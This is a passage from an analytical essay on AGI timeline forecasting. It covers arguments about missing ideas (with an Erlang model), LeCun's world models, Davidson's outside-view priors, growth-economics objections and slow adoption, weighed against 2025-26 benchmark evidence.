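His example is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, and self-play supplies endless training data of rising difficulty. But evolution and children at play use something much richer than games against a copy, with more built-in structure. Researchers have therefore found one method in a large family, probably not the most powerful one, and not the method by which evolution produced intelligence.

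Benson-Tilsen gives a similar answer to people who conclude from the "bitter lesson" that only computing power matters. The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit computing power have beaten methods that encode human knowledge of a task. Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods. He rejects the argument from fast-growing inputs on similar grounds, because the supply of original thinkers is not growing nearly as fast as the supply of chips.

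Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the evolution anchor avoids the need for ideas. He broadly agrees that developers with enough computing power could eventually find general intelligence by imitating evolution, but he expects that an early attempt would produce basically nothing, because the simulated creatures would never get far beyond what the programmers built in. Simulating physics in more detail might help, but it would take even more computing power. Shortcuts that save computing power might remove the part of the search that mattered. Evolution also took a very long series of steps that had to happen one after another, and he thinks that shortening the series would itself take significant new ideas. If he is right, even a developer who could buy 10⁴¹ FLOP would still need new ideas.

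### The waiting time for several ideas

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45 percent chance over the following 45 years or so. His median was around 2075. He called these numbers rough guesses and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs. He wrote that if he were to build a model, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions.

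An Erlang distribution gives the waiting time for several events that happen one after another. Its name comes from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. Suppose that AGI needs *k* more ideas, that researchers find them in sequence, and that they find λ ideas a year on average, with the chance of a discovery staying constant while they wait for each one. The probability that all *k* have arrived within *t* years is

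P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the probability that researchers have found fewer than *k* ideas by then. The average wait is *k*/λ. If researchers find one idea per decade, so that λ is 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Ideas still missing | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
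| 1 | 63% | 95% | 7 years |
| 2 | 26% | 80% | 17 years |
| 3 | 8% | 58% | 27 years |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% | 47 years |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1% | 77 years |

If one idea is missing, the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year. If several are missing, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises, because researchers will probably have found some of them by later years.

Because nobody knows *k*, Benson-Tilsen suggests a mixture, in which the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible number of missing ideas and averages the resulting curves using those probabilities as weights. He gave no weights, but ones that roughly reproduce his forecast are easy to find. If ideas arrive at one per decade, and there is a 15 percent chance that two are missing, a 45 percent chance that five are and a 40 percent chance that eight are, then the chance of AGI within twelve and a half years is about 6 percent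 and the median wait is 54 years, or until 2077 when counted from 2023. Nearly all of that 6 percent comes from the case in which only two ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen would then stretch the whole curve to allow for uncertainty about how many people will be doing original research.

Computing power appears nowhere in this calculation. Cheaper chips would bring the date forward only if they helped someone find an idea sooner.

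The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that ideas come in sequence. If five teams could look for five missing ideas at the same time, and each search took a decade on average, the average wait for the last idea would be about 23 years instead of 50. The estimate depends just as much on the rate at which significant ideas appear, but there is no agreed way to count them or measure that rate. The model makes Benson-Tilsen's reasoning explicit, but it isn't evidence for his inputs.

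In a later comment under the essay, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he still basically believed all of it. In July 2025, in the exchange with Demski, he put the chance that the kind of work AI laboratories do would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 percent, and in the comments he described his usual estimates as about 0.5 to 1 percent.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern computer vision, left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI. The company builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he raised about a billion dollars for it and that he considers language models useful but not a route to real intelligence. He thinks they handle sequences of symbols well but have no grounded sense of physics, causes or space, because text records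 only a narrow and abstract part of what people know.

He often supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100 and says is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as the largest models have read, though a person would need thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

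Yann LeCun's estimates of these quantities vary. In 2024, he assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that a model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. On those figures, the child has seen about fifty times as much data as the model. He drew the same conclusion from an estimate that the two had seen about the same amount, so the conclusion can't depend much on the quantities.

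Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what an eye sees is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before, while text is far less repetitive. People who are blind from birth grow up to reason well about objects and causes without any of that visual data. If anything, the equal totals show that developers have already matched the amount of data a child gets from sight. LeCun's case that text is inadequate therefore has to rest on what text leaves out, which the calculation doesn't measure.

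Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a child's exposure to language at about 100 million words by age 13, while a small language model reached a modest command of grammar only after about 300 billion tokens, a few thousand times more. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since children also see, touch and talk to people. LeCun's comparison of bytes implies that language models get the wrong kind of data, which developers could fix by collecting video and recordings of robots. The comparison of words suggests instead that the models learn inefficiently from the data they get. That is closer to Benson-Tilsen's complaint, and fixing it might require a new method of learning.

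LeCun's calculation, like Moravec's estimate from the retina, is a comparison with biology. The 20-watt objection applies to it too, because a child and a training run may use data as differently as a brain and a chip use power. LeCun's argument is easier to defend than Moravec's in one respect, because he doesn't use the number to predict a date.

LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model well supplied with data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. But a different design might not be enough. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that such a world model needs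 records of an observation, an action and the observation that followed, and counts about a billion of these samples, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text. On this analysis, data collection limits world models the way computing power limits language models. The missing ingredient would then be data, which people can gather with robots, simulators and money without waiting for a rare insight.

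LeCun's argument against relying on text alone also applies to less of AI research than it once did. DeepMind's Veo generates video, and its Genie builds simulated environments that a user can act in. The argument counts against scaling up text prediction, but has less force against a laboratory that trains on text, video and simulated environments together.

### The leap to a new hypothesis

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, looks for the gap in scientific discovery. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce between three kinds of inference:

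- Deduction applies a known rule to a case and works out the result.
- Induction derives a general rule from many cases and their results.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents a case, or a new rule, that would explain it.

He argues that language models have mastered induction, because training consists of finding patterns in data, and that they are quickly mastering deduction, as their success at formal proof shows. But he thinks they are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that scientific invention requires.

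His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907, scientists had almost no evidence against Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A neural network improves by reducing the error in its predictions, and a network trained on that data would have had almost no error left to reduce. Further training to remove the rest would more likely have added something like Vulcan than produced a new theory of space and time. Most of the observations that confirmed general relativity, such as the bending of starlight, came after Einstein had finished it.

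Einstein began from an imagined experience instead. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy calls this kind of reasoning manipulative abduction, finding an explanation by acting on a mental model. As a remedy, he proposes world models that a system can intervene in, so that it could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. He doubts that passive video generators would be enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training data.

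Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann spent more than two years on that stage, partly because they had wrongly rejected nearly correct equations, and a machine might have caught the mistake. A machine might also have identified the conflict that first bothered Einstein, between Newton's forces acting at a distance and the newer field theories. Zahavy's objection concerns the remaining step, choosing the right new principle.

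General relativity is a narrow basis for a claim about AGI, because it is about the most extreme example of scientific invention and almost no one could have come up with it. A system that did nearly all the intellectual work people do, but never produced a principle that deep, would still count as AGI on the usual definition. Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, requires an abductive leap. A system that solves such puzzles must be capable of some abduction, so the inability he describes can only concern abduction grounded in physical experience. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, since in mathematics the "experience" would be of abstract structures. His paper gives a plausible account of one discovery but reports no experiment showing that a language model could not make it another way.

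### Disagreement about what is missing

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* has a longer list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its author thinks that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that AGI will take as long to arrive as these problems take to solve.

| Who | What is missing | What might supply it |
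|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | Ideas that would let a system form and rebuild its own concepts | Several rare insights, mostly in sequence |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | Video and interaction, with a different design |
| Zahavy | The invention of explanatory hypotheses | World models that a system can experiment in |
| *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* | Six separate abilities | Basic research on each |

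These diagnoses overlap, and LeCun and Zahavy propose much the same remedy. But they can't simply be counted as four arguments for a late date, because LeCun and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how much is missing. Benson-Tilsen's warning against "we just need X" applies to "we just need world models". If he is right, LeCun's company could build working world models and still have only one useful piece of many. LeCun thinks the gap is much smaller, and his well-funded company is already working to close it.

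Critics may name different missing ideas because many are missing, in which case the time needed to find each one adds up. They may equally see that current systems fall short without knowing why, and each name the part they know best. Neither explanation implies a date for AGI. LeCun and Zahavy don't derive one from their arguments, and Benson-Tilsen's 2075 depends on guesses about how many ideas remain and how often they arrive.

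### Demski's replies

At the start of the exchange, Demski put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50 to 60 percent, though he lowered it as they talked. He agreed that the language models of the time did poorly on novel problems, needed far more data than people, and could do much less with their knowledge than a person who knew as much. But he disagreed about how hard these faults would be to fix.

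Demski's first argument was that laboratories change their methods when the old ones stall. A model trained only to predict human text can't do much better than the text people produce. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit to whatever anyone can test. Demski expected more such changes, about one every two years or faster.

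Benson-Tilsen replied that someone who saw the number of horses per carriage double from one to two to four to eight might predict a carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented replacements for horses. He thought AI's recent gains in ability came from absorbing what people had written, and that laboratories were already using that writing as fully as they could.

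Demski and Benson-Tilsen both think progress depends on new methods, but they disagree about what counts as one. Demski thought small improvements could add up, as they do when a programmer makes an algorithm a hundred times faster by fixing one thing after another. Benson-Tilsen meant ideas that most researchers never have, and that even a lucky one has only once. If each of OpenAI's two changes counts as a significant idea, and the rate holds at one every two years, five more would take a median of about nine years. At one idea a decade, the median would be about 47 years. Neither man offered a count from the history of AI to show which kind of idea the field has depended on.

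Mateusz, who attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, had compared their argument to a game of whack-a-mole in which Benson-Tilsen names a weakness, Demski suggests a fix, and there is always another weakness nobody has thought of. In his next reply, Demski accepted the comparison but not the conclusion. He said that in AI safety the first missed problem could be fatal, whereas researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again.

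Unlimited retries help only if researchers can tell when they have failed, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can in the cases that matter. Evolution selects on whole lives, so it can favour a small change in the brain whose benefits take twenty years to appear. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks with clear scores, and from small training runs that they use to plan large ones. He expects this to produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative. His worry about where researchers look is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they will keep looking there once the easy gains run out, and Demski's examples suggest that they won't.

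They also argued over data. Demski had changed his mind about the limits of language models after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. By adjusting the design and repeating the data, entrants had roughly matched GPT-2, and he thought the same approach might reach GPT-4's level with larger budgets. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. That is true, but the result still counts against the idea that this kind of network needs superhuman amounts of text to learn language.

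Demski's last reply matters most for dates, because it holds even if Benson-Tilsen is right about current models. Demski argued that AI need not be creative enough to replace researchers, so long as it speeds up their work. He thought AI research had long suffered from a gap between having ideas and implementing them. A professor's vision might take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try every untested idea in the literature, combine the ones that worked, and learn faster from the results.

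Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the search for the missing ideas, but he thought it unlikely to more than double the pace, because such ideas take long struggle and deep familiarity with a problem, and more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them. He added that the laboratories weren't working on these ideas anyway, so speeding up the laboratories would change little. On the Erlang model, doubling the pace cuts the median wait for five ideas from 47 years to 23, and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to less than five years. The size of the speed-up can therefore matter more than whether ideas are missing. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), for example, doubts that transformers will ever become transformative AI but expects them to speed the discovery of something better, and so gives a range of only two to ten years.

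Demski also worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI couldn't yet do. Benson-Tilsen dislikes demands for a precise test, since people make many sound judgements that they couldn't turn into a bet. When commenters pressed him, though, he named three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do within a few years:

- Invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as those of their human colleagues.
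- Do insightful science on their own.
- Match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times, and he would not count a small model that had learned from a larger one's internal workings.

Benson-Tilsen asks for concepts rather than proofs because he thinks AI can make a lot of progress on the parts of a problem that need only skilled manipulation of existing concepts. AI has since solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that such results give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Such a solution is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's view. He would find it much harder to explain if AI steadily produced new concepts that mathematicians adopted in their own work.

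## The view that economic history should set the starting estimate

Benson-Tilsen could only guess how many ideas AGI still needs. Some forecasters avoid that guess by starting from an outside view. They ask how long a technology usually takes to build once people set out to build it, or how fast economies usually grow.

This view holds that AGI has only a small chance of arriving in any given year, because ambitious research usually takes a long time, and that a calculation about computing power should barely change that estimate. It also holds, as a separate claim about AGI's effects, that income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for 150 years, so a forecast of sudden acceleration needs strong evidence.

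People often treat these claims as one, partly because of how forecasters define their target. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra's draft used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times its usual pace. A date for that kind of AI is a forecast of both its arrival and its effects. AI researchers give very different dates for the two. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording can shift answers to such surveys by ten to fifteen years, far less than this 69-year gap.

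### A rule for repeated failure

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, worked out in detail an outside view of when AGI will arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability the person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

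He starts with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If nothing is known about that chance beforehand, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, that gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance in the next sixteen. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

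Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*. Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. At the value he prefers for it, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance within the next *m* years is

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent. *N* is also easy to interpret, because a forecaster who picks 1 in 300 gives even odds of success within the first 299 years.

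The formula weakens a common argument for late dates, that people have tried to build AGI for decades and failed. Sixty-four years of failure reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66, but they reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must be relying on a different belief, that even in 1956 a reasonable person would have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

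The result then depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes, or sets of past cases he counts as similar. The last column shows the result of his formula for each class.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
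| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. It includes eleven historical successes, which took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300, adding that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

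### Counting computing power instead of years

Davidson also considers defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research effort on AI, instead of as a year. AI research had been growing faster than research in general, so this definition raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

In a third version, each 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run counts as a trial. Davidson starts counting from the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3's training run was nearly 18 orders of magnitude larger, which amounts to about 4,100 trials. He expected roughly 770 more trials by 2036 if the largest run that year cost $100 million, or 1,470 if it cost $100 billion.

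Davidson sets the first-trial chance by comparing computing power with research. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold efficiency gain, or about five and a half doublings, over a period when total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. This gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with the cheaper run and 13 percent with the more expensive one. Adding versions that use the brain and evolution as guides raises his central estimate to 15 percent.

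This version assumes that computing power drives progress but doesn't need comparisons with biology, so it shows how much those comparisons contribute to Cotra's forecast. Without them, Davidson's settings imply about a 28 percent chance that AGI needs no more than the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution anchor, compared with more than 80 percent under Cotra's weights. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cotra measures requirements using 2020 methods and Davidson counts computing power without adjusting for methods. But the difference is large, and someone who rejects the biological anchors loses most of the reason to think the requirement could be met this century.

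Davidson combines the three versions, with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gets an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, as Benson-Tilsen believes. Such models make early success unlikely, but after about fifty years their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple rule's. This is because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left, and there may be only one. The estimate for 2036 drops well below the simple rule's only if the forecaster claims to know that several steps remain. Benson-Tilsen thinks several do, but he bases this on his view of how language models work. The historical record of inventions doesn't show whether he is right.

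### How far a model should move the estimate

Davidson calls his result a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence should change. The claim that a compute-based model should barely change that estimate goes further than he does.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts Davidson's combined estimate at about 11 percent by 2050, compared with 47 percent in Cotra's forecast. Moving from the first estimate to the second raises the odds from about 1:8 to about 9:10, a factor of seven. A forecaster who starts at 11 percent should move all the way to 47 percent if the evidence behind Cotra's model is seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks that evidence is only twice as likely should stop at 20 percent.

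A factor of seven is substantial, but people often encounter evidence that strong. Starting from history therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast. The forecaster still has to judge the model on its merits, which the outside view seemed to make unnecessary. Cotra's spreadsheet has no setting for a prior of this kind, though a user could imitate one by giving more probability to very large requirements.

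The prior also takes no account of what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Now it makes them too low. By the end of 2026 there will have been six more years without AGI, which will have lowered the calendar version's chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. The drop would have been the same if AI had made no progress in those years.

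### Ten thousand years or a hundred and fifty

The claim about effects mostly concerns explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year. In his report on the subject, Davidson describes two historical records that point to opposite conclusions.

Since about 1870, income per person in the United States, which economists often use to represent the technological frontier, has grown by about 2 percent a year. If that continues, there will be no explosive growth this century. But annual growth in total world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred. Extending that pattern gives annual growth of 30 percent within a few decades.

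Many growth economists explain both records with a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then the number of researchers has kept growing, but each advance has taken more research than the last, and the two trends have roughly balanced. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers and other workers, because higher output could then pay for more AI, which could produce more ideas.

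A forecaster who counts only the past 150 years as similar to the future will therefore find explosive growth very unlikely, while one who counts the past 10,000 will find it plausible. The recent data are much better, and Davidson gives them more weight for the near future, but he gives the longer record increasing weight as the forecast extends further. I find neither record decisive, because the answer depends on whether AI would restart the loop, and no past economy had anything like AI.

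Economists have mostly chosen the shorter record. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every respondent was at least 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. But the researchers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and hadn't mentioned AI, so they had partly chosen the reference class for the respondents. The respondents also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

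### Roodman's model

David Roodman, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a forecast from the longer record by fitting a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. On this curve, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Faster growth brings the next 3.5-fold increase sooner, so each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before, and the curve goes to infinity in 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally. His model, which also allows for random variation, gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth will reach 30 percent by 2043.

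Without the random variation, the waiting time follows from a short formula, in which *g* is the current growth rate written as a decimal:

years until 30 percent growth = 1.8 × (1/g − 1/0.30)

The answer depends heavily on *g*. Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy, so it predicted about 7 percent for 2020. World growth had averaged about 3.5 percent over the previous twenty years, and growth at the frontier was about 2 percent. Davidson adjusted the model to start from the observed rates.

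| Growth rate assumed for 2020 | Year of 30% growth, by the formula | Year of 30% growth, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own prediction | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world average | 2065 | About 2075 |
| 2%, recent growth at the frontier | 2104 | 2110 or later |

Changing the starting rate alone moves the date by almost seventy years. Davidson gives his adjusted versions more weight than the original, though he doesn't say they are better, since the recent period may have been unusually slow.

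His more basic reason not to use the model to predict when AI will arrive is that it assumes higher output leads to more people, which stopped being true around 1880. AI might restore this feedback loop in another form, but the model can describe the resulting growth only once such AI exists, so using it to predict AI's arrival assumes that AI has already arrived. The same method would have misled people for decades, because the predicted date of explosive growth kept moving later. Roodman's work is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2 percent, but it is very little evidence about when AGI will come.

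### The slowest sector

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report on growth, accepted that growth had sped up in the past but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He distrusted the argument that growth rose tenfold before and could do so again. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought it more reliable to say that growth rose by about three percentage points, and no economy has ever added anything close to thirty. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth, which is a fair reply to anyone who rules out 30 percent but gives no reason to expect it.

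Jones's main argument is that bottlenecks limit growth. As a sector becomes more productive, its prices drop and its share of the economy shrinks, so total growth moves towards the rate of whatever improves slowest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose an economy produces meals and software in fixed proportions, and each takes half of all working time at first. Software productivity grows by 30 percent a year and meal productivity by 1 percent. Total output grows by 13.7 percent in the first year, while software still uses a lot of labour. Growth falls to 2.7 percent by the eleventh year and 1.1 percent by the twenty-first. Software is then about 250 times as productive as at the start, but almost all working time goes into making meals.

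Jones also gives real examples, such as a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine in 2018. Yet farming has dropped from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The cost of computation has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades without speeding up growth in the economy as a whole. Compute-based models rest on this trend, so its history is a reason not to infer economic effects directly from growth in computing power. AI could drive every car, he adds, without getting passengers across town any faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since physicists may have to wait years for someone to build the machine that tests a new theory.

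The argument weakens as AI can do more of the work. In an economy like the one in the example, if AI makes 95 percent of the work almost free, output can rise twentyfold before the other 5 percent limits it. At 30 percent a year, a twentyfold rise takes more than eleven years. Bottlenecks can therefore limit how long explosive growth lasts without preventing it from starting. Davidson replied similarly that expert advice, teaching and design are scarce today, and that AI could expand them enormously before they stopped mattering to total output. Later models that combine computing power with economics, such as Epoch AI's GATE, are meant to quantify these effects.

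Davidson also suggested that average income could rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure, if everyone bought what people who spend a million dollars a year buy now. This argument seems much weaker to me. Many things rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations, are expensive because there are few of them, and AI can't supply them to everyone.

### Slow adoption

While Jones asks what AI could do for an economy that used it fully, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor ask how long people would take to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity, and they expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades.

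"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage has its own limits. For instance, a model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for legal work, which differs from answering exam questions. The paper's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which required changes to how firms were organised. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to gather experience on real roads, and could do so only as fast as safety allowed.

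This is a claim about AI's effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They say that readers who came to favor their view after a disappointing OpenAI release had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. The view is therefore compatible with an early date for AGI. It is also hard to test with the measurements AI researchers usually make, because only the speed and results of adoption can count against it.

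They have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 guide they explained that they had barely discussed it because better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the technology. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

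The exception for a discontinuity matters because many people who expect AGI soon expect it to come with recursive self-improvement. Narayanan doesn't think recursive self-improvement would make the change sudden. He argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will put everyone out of work at once. But the analogy with electricity is weakest in this case, since electric motors couldn't redesign factories or train their workers.

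### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky took up both claims in 2021. He thought people who find a forecast "too wild" usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes it look very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the vast majority of start-ups. He looked for a comparison that would make transformative AI this century look very unlikely, and didn't find one.

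On AI timelines, Karnofsky pointed to Davidson's probabilities of 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. His own estimates for those dates were more than 10 percent, about 50 percent and about two-thirds. He called Davidson's numbers lower but not much lower, which understates the gap for the later dates. Moving from 13 to 50 percent takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by almost seven, about the same as Cotra's forecast for 2050 requires. Karnofsky is right that this is an ordinary burden of proof, but he still has to supply the evidence.

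On effects, he answered that steady growth is the exception, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. He nevertheless conceded that the absence of any recent acceleration was a good reason to doubt that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. That is reasonable if AI has to transform the economy gradually on its way to AGI, but it has less force if most of the effects come after AGI, as the slow-adoption view implies.

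### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

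This bears mainly on arrival. The projects are much closer to paid work than an exam is, and a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is the kind of evidence that Davidson's prior leaves out. It bears on effects only indirectly, because better results remove one obstacle to adoption but the index doesn't measure how many clients have handed their projects to AI.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They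 reached 94 percent by September.

Most of this evidence also concerns arrival. It counts against letting past rates of change override what is known about AI, at least over a year or two. It doesn't show that the same forecasters are wrong about AGI, because they can underestimate test scores and still be right that the last steps will take a long time.

One of Todd's results concerns AI's economic effects. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the companies reached $100 billion by July. That is still less than 0.1% of world output.

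Productivity estimates are the most direct evidence of AI's economic effects, and the early ones favour slow adoption. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers got about a quarter more done in the hours they used it. Even a gain of 0.875 points is less than half of an ordinary year's growth at the frontier.

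## The defence that computing power gives a bound, not a date

All three objections assume that Bio Anchors predicts how and when transformative AI will arrive. Its defenders answer that the model gives a date for only one method, which needs a great deal of computing power, and that someone may well find a less demanding one first. On this reading the date is a soft upper bound, so transformative AI could easily arrive sooner but probably not much later.

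### One costly route among many

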